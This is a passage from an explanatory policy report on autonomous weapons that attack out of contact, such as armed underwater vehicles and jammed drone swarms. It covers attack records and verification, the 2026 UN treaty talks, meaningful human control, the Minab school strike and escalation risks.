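| Raw sensor data from before and during the attack | What was there, and could a person have recognised it? |
| Model version and settings | Which software chose the target? |
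| Labels, confidence scores and threshold | How close was the decision? |
| Estimated position and possible error | Was the target inside the permitted area? |
| Limits in force and the monitor's decisions | Did the weapon break a limit, or had people set a bad one? |
| Last orders received, with times | Had anyone tried to stop the attack? |

With the raw data and the exact model, engineers can replay the attack and see whether the model makes the same mistake. If they have only the label and score, they know that the model output "Class K, 0.97" but not what sound it was responding to.

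Storage is a minor problem. An underwater microphone that takes 96,000 samples a second, at two bytes each, produces about 17 GB a day, so ten days of recordings would fit on a memory card.

Engineers can protect records with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code. If each log entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later hash, and the final one will no longer match a copy kept elsewhere. An AUV could send that copy home even over a very slow link, since a 256-bit hash takes less than three seconds at 100 bit/s. But a hash cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

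Weapons that operate out of contact often destroy or lose their records. A one-way attack drone carries its memory close to an explosive charge. It can send its data before impact if it has a link, but if it is jammed, the only copy may be on board. Tougher memory would add weight and cost to a $2,000 drone. An AUV may sink in water too deep for its owners to recover it, and a beacon that helped them find the wreck could also help an enemy find it.

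Firing a torpedo reveals an AUV's presence, so it then has less reason to stay silent. It could send a 100-byte summary of the attack in eight seconds at 100 bit/s, or release a buoy containing a fuller log. The summary could give the position, the score and the limits in force, but not the sound that led to the attack.

Militaries also have a reason to prevent records from surviving. Ukrainian investigators recovered computers from the wreckage of Russian drones, and an enemy could learn a model's weaknesses or target profile from such a computer. Designers can encrypt the memory so that an enemy can't read it, but then outside investigators can't read it either unless the owner provides the key. Missing records would also be a problem for the incident repository proposed in the Senate.

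### Sealed records for outside inspectors

A drone's hardware does not show whether a person or the software will choose its targets, so inspectors checking it in advance would have to read the software. But Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces would find this much too intrusive and could quickly load a different version after the inspection.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that supports a ban on autonomous weapons. Their method, which Altmann later refined, would work roughly like this:

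1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores a hash of this record and the time of the order to attack.
3. The console sends this information to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired. If the order came first and the information arrived, the weapon was in contact with that console.
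4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks, at random or because something looks suspicious, and ask for the records. If the hashes match, nobody has altered them.

Suspicious signs could include reactions too fast for a person, or more separate groups of drones than the available operators could control. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

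The proposal is poorly suited to weapons out of contact, because it is meant to show that a person ordered each attack over a working link. If jamming cut off a drone after its operator had marked a truck, the console would still have a record of the operator's choice, but nothing would confirm that the drone had attacked that truck. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests sending the data to the console before the attack, which also requires a link, and says the rules for such weapons need more work.

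A navy could adapt the method to limits set before launch by giving an outside organisation a hash of the AUV's orders, limits and model before it sailed. After a disputed sinking, the navy could hand over the files, and the hash would show whether anyone had changed them. This would not prove that the AUV had carried those files or followed them.

The main objection is that the records contain military secrets. Gubrud and Altmann respond that the hashes reveal nothing useful by themselves, and that a state would release the records only when they no longer mattered to the fighting. Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much longer than a year. That delay may be long enough for video of a strike on a truck. But a sonar recording could stay sensitive for decades, because it could reveal how well a navy can detect a class of submarine that is still in service.

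A state could also refuse to hand over a record or say that it was lost, which would be plausible if the drone had exploded or the AUV had sunk. It could keep some weapons off the treaty organisation's register. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and that lack of political will is the main obstacle.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspections and intelligence should reveal any violation large enough to threaten another country's security. In 2013 they expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing that would be hard to hide. That expectation now looks too optimistic for small drones. The reported "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar needed only ten quadcopters and became public about two years later.

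States could start without a treaty by giving hashes of their recordings to an intermediary they trust, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. This would mainly help a government disprove a false accusation.

### What the public can find out

After revising its directive in 2023, the Pentagon declined to say which autonomous weapons had gone through the senior review. A senior official told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that reviews under the revised directive had begun, but that the details were "not unclassified". A spokesperson later gave no reason for withholding the information.

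Keeping a particular weapon's weaknesses secret is easy to justify. Publishing the total number of reviews, refusals and waivers would reveal much less. The Pentagon disclosed one such figure in 2019, which was zero at that time.

The public has also lost access to the test office's annual reports. By 31 July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department identity card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is plausible, since a language model can compare decades of reports quickly, but adversaries had years to copy the old ones, so removing them now does little to keep them secret. Withholding future reports would matter more,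 because the public would not learn how the first armed AUVs performed in their tests.

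## What have states agreed with one another?

States have agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon and on a list of ways to keep people in control of one, but neither is binding. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to turn this material into an international instrument, but did not decide whether it will be a treaty. The measures they have discussed would probably let an armed AUV hunt submarines out of contact if people limited its mission and set an expiry time on its permission to attack.

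### A convention that any member can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many states want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. The existing rules on mines do little to regulate underwater weapons because they exclude anti-ship mines.

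The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. They began discussing autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group for "elements of an instrument", meaning material that diplomats could later turn into a treaty or something weaker. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026.

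### What the experts' text would mean for a weapon without a link

The definition resembles the American one. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target profile. In a United Nations transcript of the September talks, the group's Dutch chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. It would cover an AUV that hunts Class K submarines, but not a drone that can only fly on to a marked truck.

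Diplomats argued for days over the order of a few words in this definition, which excludes weapons that attack "the specific group of targets" chosen by people. The Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. Pakistan feared that a military could describe a group by its appearance, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, and then claim that software attacking anyone who fitted the description was not an autonomous weapon.

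Pakistan's side lost, but the chair recorded an interpretation that addresses much of its concern. Under this interpretation, the attackers themselves must have determined the group, such as a particular formation, rather than a class of targets from which the software picks. This does not settle whether the tanks in Just Security's example remain a group after they scatter.

The group's detailed measures for human control are in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December. Under the draft, states "should" limit the types of target and the "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". They should also ensure that weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The table shows how the draft would apply to two weapons that are out of contact.

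| Measure in the December 2025 draft | AUV on its ten-day patrol | Swarm that has lost its link |
|---|---|---|
| Limit targets, time, area and number of attacks | Yes: one class of submarine, ten days, 600 km² and two torpedoes | Yes, but a shared cap on attacks may fail if the swarm splits |
| Stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission | Yes, if its model and limits are fixed before launch | Doubtful, if the drones can add new kinds of target |
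| Allow timely deactivation, or build in self-deactivation | Yes, through the 36-hour expiry | Only if the drones' permission to attack expires |
| Keep the weapon inside a perimeter and attack only military objects | Yes, as long as its navigation and recognition work | The same |

The most important words in the draft for these weapons are "and/or", because they make self-deactivation an alternative to deactivation by the state. An AUV that made contact once a day would probably fail if states had to be able to deactivate it themselves, but it can pass if it can deactivate itself. Like the American directive, the draft sets no maximum area or duration.

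Negotiators weakened the text before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the terms most directly relevant to learned models. It still calls for measures that allow people to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances.

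The chair also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In another transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Germany accepted the deletion but wants to return to the issue in any future negotiations.

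States also disagreed about whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". OhmyNews reports that the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea wanted control first, while China, Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil wanted judgement first. Egypt warned that if control came first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine. A runtime monitor on an AUV is such a device, and its effectiveness depends on the limits people set for it.

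The final text puts control first, but Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence. Under that sentence, however control works, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" to comply with humanitarian law, and must put the measures into practice. This supports careful planning before launch but does not clearly require anyone to judge the particular target. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

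A late draft also qualified one paragraph on human judgement with the words "as feasible". Sri Lanka objected that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The objection matters for any weapon built to work without a communications link, because its owners could always say that supervision was not feasible.

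### Why states disagree about new rules

Austria, Switzerland, Norway and many other states favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret existing law in its own way.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons.

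The second restriction would rule out targeting objects that are military only while an army is using them, such as a borrowed truck. Under the two restrictions, the reported "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar would be illegal because the drones searched for people. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia would break the second restriction if it was looking for propane tanks, which are not military by nature. The Class K patrol could be legal, even though a submarine has a crew, because its target profile describes a vessel.

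Russia says existing humanitarian law is enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that there was no convincing reason for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how.

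The United States also maintains that existing law is sufficient, and it spent much of the September talks on legal precision. It objected, for example, to a statement that humanitarian law applies whatever technology a weapon uses, because some rules cover only particular technologies, such as mines. It also rejected a provision on legal reviews of modified weapons. This objection is harder to explain, because the Pentagon's own directive requires a new review when an autonomous weapon changes substantially.

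The law already covers these weapons, as Russia and the United States say, but lawyers disagree about how much of the legal judgement a commander can complete before launch. A treaty could settle this. Whether autonomous weapons reduce harm depends on how well they recognise targets in real conditions, and published tests of recognition models give little reason to trust them outside familiar surroundings.

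China supports developing rules within the convention and sided with Ireland and Norway on putting human judgement first, but it wants all the states involved to agree on any further mandate. It has also defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a ban might affect very few weapons.

Ukraine has used AI-guided drones on a large scale, but its delegate supported the September draft without asking for substantive changes and called the principles of humanity and military necessity a minimum basis for future regulation. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that favoured or would accept a protocol. A protocol based on the experts' definition might place few limits on Ukraine, because it would not cover drones that can only finish an attack on a target their operator has marked.

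Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the September consensus but said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that, according to diplomats, some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

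The talks ran past their last scheduled day and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. It could recommend a binding protocol, but all 128 members would have to accept it. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, notes that the decision creates no new restrictions by itself.

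Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. The group now has to produce an instrument rather than just hold another round of discussion, but the states that blocked negotiations can also block the result.

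Negotiators who need consensus normally trade concessions until they agree. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) found that several great powers in these talks consistently opposed new rules and that weaker states responded by forming coalitions. According to Geith, the combination hindered the trading of concessions, which helps to explain the slow progress. The experts did reach consensus in September, but partly by deleting what they could not agree on.

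### Could the majority go ahead without the others?

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. They voted in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority. A similar resolution in 2025 won 156 votes, with the United States and Russia against. That earlier resolution asked the convention's members to complete their text "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports.

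These resolutions are not binding, and a vote for one does not commit a state to accept a strict treaty. Support for starting negotiations within the convention was narrower. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them members of the convention.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) recommended a procedure to use if consensus failed. Any member can propose a new protocol, and a majority, which 70 of the 128 members would form, can then require a conference to consider it. That would get around a veto on starting negotiations, but the conference would probably try to decide by consensus as well.

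Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then write stricter rules, perhaps limiting how long a weapon may operate without contact. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and they would probably stay out of a new one. The treaty might still discourage suppliers in member states and make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the countries building the largest armed AUVs. Russia has said that moving the talks elsewhere would be counterproductive.

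### Promises without a treaty

Governments have also made political commitments that have no legal force. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Under the declaration, which closely follows American policy, senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and militaries should test their systems for well-defined purposes and build in safeguards. The declaration mentions the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways only as an example of a safeguard, so it does not rule out weapons that nobody can communicate with.

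A separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has lost support from the largest powers. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

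US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

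Xi and President Biden had made a firmer commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement. The one Bessent described would cover far more weapons, but without a text, nobody can tell whether a commander who approved an AUV's patrol ten days before it fired would count as "involved".

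## Is human judgement at launch enough for a weapon that kills out of contact?

Judgement at launch is enough if the commander can foresee what the weapon will encounter and little is likely to change before it strikes. A torpedo on a five-minute run usually meets that standard. A ten-day patrol can meet it only under tight limits, and a swarm that searches a town for trucks after losing contact probably can't.

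### Weapons that nobody could call back

Armies have long used weapons they could not recall, and an artillery crew is still considered responsible after it fires a shell, even though it often can't see whom the shell will hit. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives the example of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away and is very unlikely to know who is there. Someone who lays a mine can't know in advance who its victim will be. If people are responsible for what these weapons do, it is not obvious why they couldn't be responsible for what a drone does when it picks its own target.

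There is also a precedent at sea in CAPTOR, a moored capsule that fires a torpedo at passing submarines. As Sparrow and Lucas (2016) point out in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, navies have used versions of it since 1979 without much international protest.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the legal researcher Mark Roorda's argument that existing military procedures already provide enough control. Roorda reasons that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, they are to blame for that decision, so a person is responsible for the attack in either case.

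People may even judge better before launch than during an attack. Staff who plan a patrol can spend days studying charts and intelligence reports and consulting lawyers, while the operator of 50 drones in the earlier example had six seconds to judge each proposed target.

### How the decision loses its content

The case for relying on human judgement at launch gets weaker the longer a weapon stays out of contact. Suppose that each day there is a 2% chance of an event, such as a ceasefire, that would make the commander withdraw approval. The chance that the approval is still sound after t days is 0.98ᵗ, or 82% after ten days. On the Class K patrol, the AUV's permission to attack expires after 36 hours unless people ashore renew it, which keeps the chance at 97% or higher. The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people ashore learn of every such event before they renew the permission.

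A broad target profile also weakens the decision. A commander who approves attacks on any military truck in a valley, instead of on one marked truck, has judged only a description, and the software decides which vehicles fit it. If a hundred vehicles use the valley road, the order could lead to an attack on any of them without the commander having examined it.

The CAPTOR mine is a weaker precedent than it seems. Sparrow and Lucas note that it stays where it is moored, that surface crews have little to fear from it because it hunts submarines, and that it had not killed any noncombatants by the time they wrote. An AUV that roams and attacks surface ships would lack the first two advantages. They also worry that merchant ships might avoid any waters where such weapons operate, even if the risk were tiny.

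Launch orders must also allow for enemies who have stopped fighting. Attacking a ship that has surrendered is unlawful, but Sparrow and Lucas doubt that software can reliably recognise surrender from flags, signal lights or a change in behaviour. Warships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" for this purpose. The Class K patrol avoids part of the problem because the AUV may attack only submerged submarines, and a crew that wanted to surrender would normally surface. However, the AUV could still attack a crippled submarine that could neither fight nor surface.

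Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. This requirement would rule out both CAPTOR and the patrol. It seems too strict for deep water without civilian traffic, where a person who heard the same sound might not identify the target much better than the AUV could. It is much more persuasive on a busy road, where one look could reveal a bus.

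### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, take a middle position. They treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and set two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires anyone to be in contact with the weapon when it strikes.

The first condition, tracking, requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It would detect any children at the target and hold its fire, and it would not report children who were not there. Good results alone do not prove that a weapon meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that correctly told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The network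 that recognised military vehicles from the ground around them had the same fault.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the weapon to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them to account for it. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's choice to drink before driving. Suppose a weapon's engineers know its weaknesses but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then no one meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

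Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance in time and space, but they object that he assumes commanders can do what the procedures require. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its crew was trained.

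The table applies both conditions to the Class K patrol and to a swarm that has lost its link and may attack any military truck in an area.

| Question | AUV on its ten-day patrol | Jammed swarm |
|---|---|---|
| What can it respond to? | Sound, depth, time and estimated position | The look of a vehicle, time and estimated position |
| Which reasons not to attack could it miss? | A ceasefire since the last contact, or a submarine's neutral nationality | Civilians inside a truck, or an order to stop |
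| Who could answer for it? | A commander who has studied the test results, the navigation drift and the limits | A commander, if anyone can predict how the drones will behave together |
| Is it under meaningful human control? | Possibly, if neutral submarines stay out of the box and the permission expires | Probably not, unless the drones break off when they lose the link |

The AUV's main weakness in tracking is that it responds to the sound of Class K, not to a submarine's nationality. Its commander can make up for this by choosing the right waters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope safely with cyclists.

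The swarm would come closer to passing if an operator had marked each truck before the jamming began, because a person would have looked at every target. It would still miss any reason to stop that arose afterwards.

Critics can object that the tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count. During the ceasefire, the AUV still follows its commander's orders but no longer does what the government wants. The two philosophers accept that people may disagree about this. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under meaningful human control, so passing both tests doesn't make an attack right. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) raises another difficulty, which is that human reasons may not determine a single answer. If two conscientious officers disagree about whether to sink a damaged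 submarine heading home, it is unclear what the AUV should track.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also do not propose a threshold for how reliably a weapon must respond to the facts, though they say that people may need to set one. Their conditions are therefore more useful for finding what is missing from a launch decision than for certifying that the decision was good enough.

### Is it wrong to let a machine kill a person?

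Some people would object to these weapons even if they never made a mistake. Sparrow bases his version of the objection on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons. On this view, a soldier who decides to kill an enemy combatant still stands in a relationship with that person. If a machine selects the target, nobody has decided whether this particular person should live or die.

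One reply is that the machine is only a tool and the officer who launched it is the killer. Sparrow concedes that this may be the better description of many such weapons. The officer doesn't know who will die, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile.

Sparrow therefore makes a more modest argument, that what counts as respect depends partly on shared conventions. For example, mutilating a dead soldier is wrong even though the soldier cannot suffer. Opinion research has found strong public hostility to robots that kill people, and Sparrow thinks this is because sending one treats human beings like vermin. He admits that this argument is much weaker than many campaigners would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. Its weakness is that conventions change, and people might get used to these weapons as they did to submarines.

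*Bez prawa do litości* (2020), a Polish journal article whose title means "without the right to mercy", reviews four versions of the argument from dignity. It finds only one that is both valid and distinct from other objections, which is that a machine cannot show mercy. A soldier may decide not to shoot an enemy who is lawful to kill, while a drone attacks whatever fits its target profile. The article concludes that this does not justify a global ban. Shells and cruise missiles cannot show mercy either, though the people who fire them can still decide not to fire.

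The argument from dignity applies to an attack on a submarine, because the commander knows that a hit will probably kill the crew, but it largely doesn't apply to an attack on an unoccupied radar or another AUV, where nobody intends to kill a person.

The objection is somewhat weaker at sea. As Sparrow and Lucas explain, an attacker can rarely target some of the people on a ship without endangering all of them, so naval law and ethics have long focused on the vessel. A submarine captain who fires a torpedo doesn't consider each enemy sailor either. But the captain can still decide to let the other submarine go, which an AUV can do only if its orders provide for it.

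### Could machines be more restrained than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might one day behave better in battle than people. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in doubtful cases. It feels no fear or anger. It also need not force new information to fit expectations, a human error that Arkin believes contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

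Arkin supports the comparison with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect.

The survey shows how far people fall short, but not that a machine would do better. It also concerns angry troops among civilians, so it is a poor guide to submarine warfare. For an armed AUV, Arkin's most relevant point is that it has no crew to protect, so it can let a doubtful contact go. But it will do this only if its commanders set a strict threshold for attacking and do not order it to defend itself whatever the consequences.

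Sparrow objects that average human conduct is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse this by saying that others kill three. Commanders can demand full compliance from soldiers, even if they seldom get it. But when they launch a machine with a known error rate, they accept some of its mistakes in advance. Sparrow thinks only someone who cares solely about the number of civilian deaths could defend accepting them.

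That seems too strong, because every weapon sometimes misses, and the law already requires attackers to prefer the feasible option that harms fewer civilians. Error rates are therefore relevant, but comparing them requires trials in which people and machines face the same kinds of targets in similar conditions. Arkin's evidence did not include any such trials.

Arkin (2015) also limited the argument by supporting a moratorium on developing and deploying such weapons until researchers could show that they would reduce civilian deaths. He wanted to confine them to narrow missions alongside soldiers, in wars between states rather than counterinsurgencies, and to design them so that a person could override them while they operated. Nobody can override a jammed swarm or an AUV between contacts, so neither meets that last condition. People who cite Arkin in favour of weapons that operate out of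 contact have to explain what would replace the override.

### What the Minab strike shows about human approval

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The case matters here because people had chosen and approved the target; a Tomahawk sent to a fixed location does not search for one itself.

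Some of the facts are well documented. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017 and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds.

The causes are less certain, because the main account comes from unnamed officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon has not published. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the Pentagon had still not released them and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

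| Claim | Who makes it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The military's records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. | Officials involved in the investigation | Why nobody corrected them. An analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a separate system. |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven, Palantir's targeting software, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. | The same officials | Why they expected this. Palantir says it was not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. |
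| Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. | People involved in the review | Whether slower work would have revealed the error |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection staff reviewed the site. | People with knowledge of the cuts, and officials involved in the investigation | Whether a review would have raised doubts |
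| The strike was a war crime. | A UN fact-finding mission, which found "reasonable grounds" for this | No court has ruled on it. |

The UN mission described the crime as "launching indiscriminate attacks", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

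Even without knowing how much the software contributed, we can see that human approval did not guarantee sound judgement, because people approved the target and the missiles hit a school. The experiments on automation bias described earlier make it plausible that people relied too heavily on Maven, but they can't establish that this happened here. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

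Minab is also a warning about relying on judgement at launch. The planners had advantages that defenders of this approach emphasise, including a fixed target and a formal review, but they reportedly used information almost a decade out of date. A link to the missiles would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at the site and recognised the school. An AUV's commander could make the same kind of mistake by relying on an old ferry route or an outdated list of which navies operate Class K.

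### Does war make these weapons necessary?

Militaries want weapons that can act alone mainly because communications can be jammed and underwater vehicles need to stay silent. Sparrow and Lucas argue that an uncrewed submersible has to operate autonomously to be effective. In air combat, victory may also depend on decisions made in seconds.

These arguments support different amounts of autonomy. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has marked, but a weaker reason to let it find another target. Speed matters for a gun that protects a ship from missiles, but hardly for an AUV that could follow a submarine for hours. The need for silence explains why the AUV must navigate alone, but it doesn't justify letting the AUV fire unless reporting the submarine to a crewed vessel would be inadequate.

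A wargame about Taiwan suggests that armed AUVs would be useful but not essential. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, Holliday and colleagues, 2026) found that long-range AUVs showed promise for surveillance before a conflict, for clearing mines, and for swarming attacks in narrow passages. The first two uses do not require permission to attack ships. The AUVs were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait, and the team expected large numbers of them to contribute to a defence but not to decide its outcome.

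Another argument is that an opponent with fewer scruples will use such weapons anyway, as Russia may already do with the V2U. A military that refused to use them might lose some engagements, which matters if it is defending people against an invasion. But the V2U's reported use does not show that a drone that picks its own targets is more effective than one with a fibre-optic cable and an operator. An enemy's violations also do not remove a commander's duty to protect civilians.

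### Could an attack nobody ordered widen a war?

Analysts worry about "flash wars", in which automated forces react to one another faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses this fear and the risk that fast autonomous weapons could cause escalation neither side intended.

In a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To signal resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. In a real crisis, an opponent might miss that signal, because a software setting is invisible from outside. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

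One exploratory game can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is. A newer game, in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), raises a separate concern about AI that makes strategic decisions. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, and they argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI to escalate. That uncertainty matters less for an AUV that only recognises sounds than for a language model that plans a campaign.

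CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* finds that states may act more aggressively when none of their own personnel are at risk, and that they have not settled how serious an attack on an uncrewed vehicle is. When China seized the American underwater glider in 2016, it called the glider a hazard to navigation and the United States called the seizure unlawful, but the two sides had time to talk because nobody had fired.

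An armed AUV near nuclear-armed submarines would be far more dangerous. Several states keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. If an AUV mistook one of these submarines for an ordinary attack submarine and sank it, the submarine's government might think that someone was trying to destroy its nuclear forces. The AUV's owners might not know about the sinking soon enough to explain quickly that it was a mistake. Even an unarmed AUV that followed such a submarine could cause alarm, because the crew could not tell whether it was armed.

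A commander can reduce this risk by keeping the permitted area well away from the waters where these submarines are likely to patrol. A narrow target profile helps less if missile submarines and attack submarines sound alike, or if the same class can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. Governments could also agree on areas that armed AUVs must avoid, similar to the confidence-building measures that CNAS (2024), an American think tank, proposes for US and Chinese uncrewed systems. The areas would have to be very large, because asking for a small one would reveal where a navy's submarines hide.
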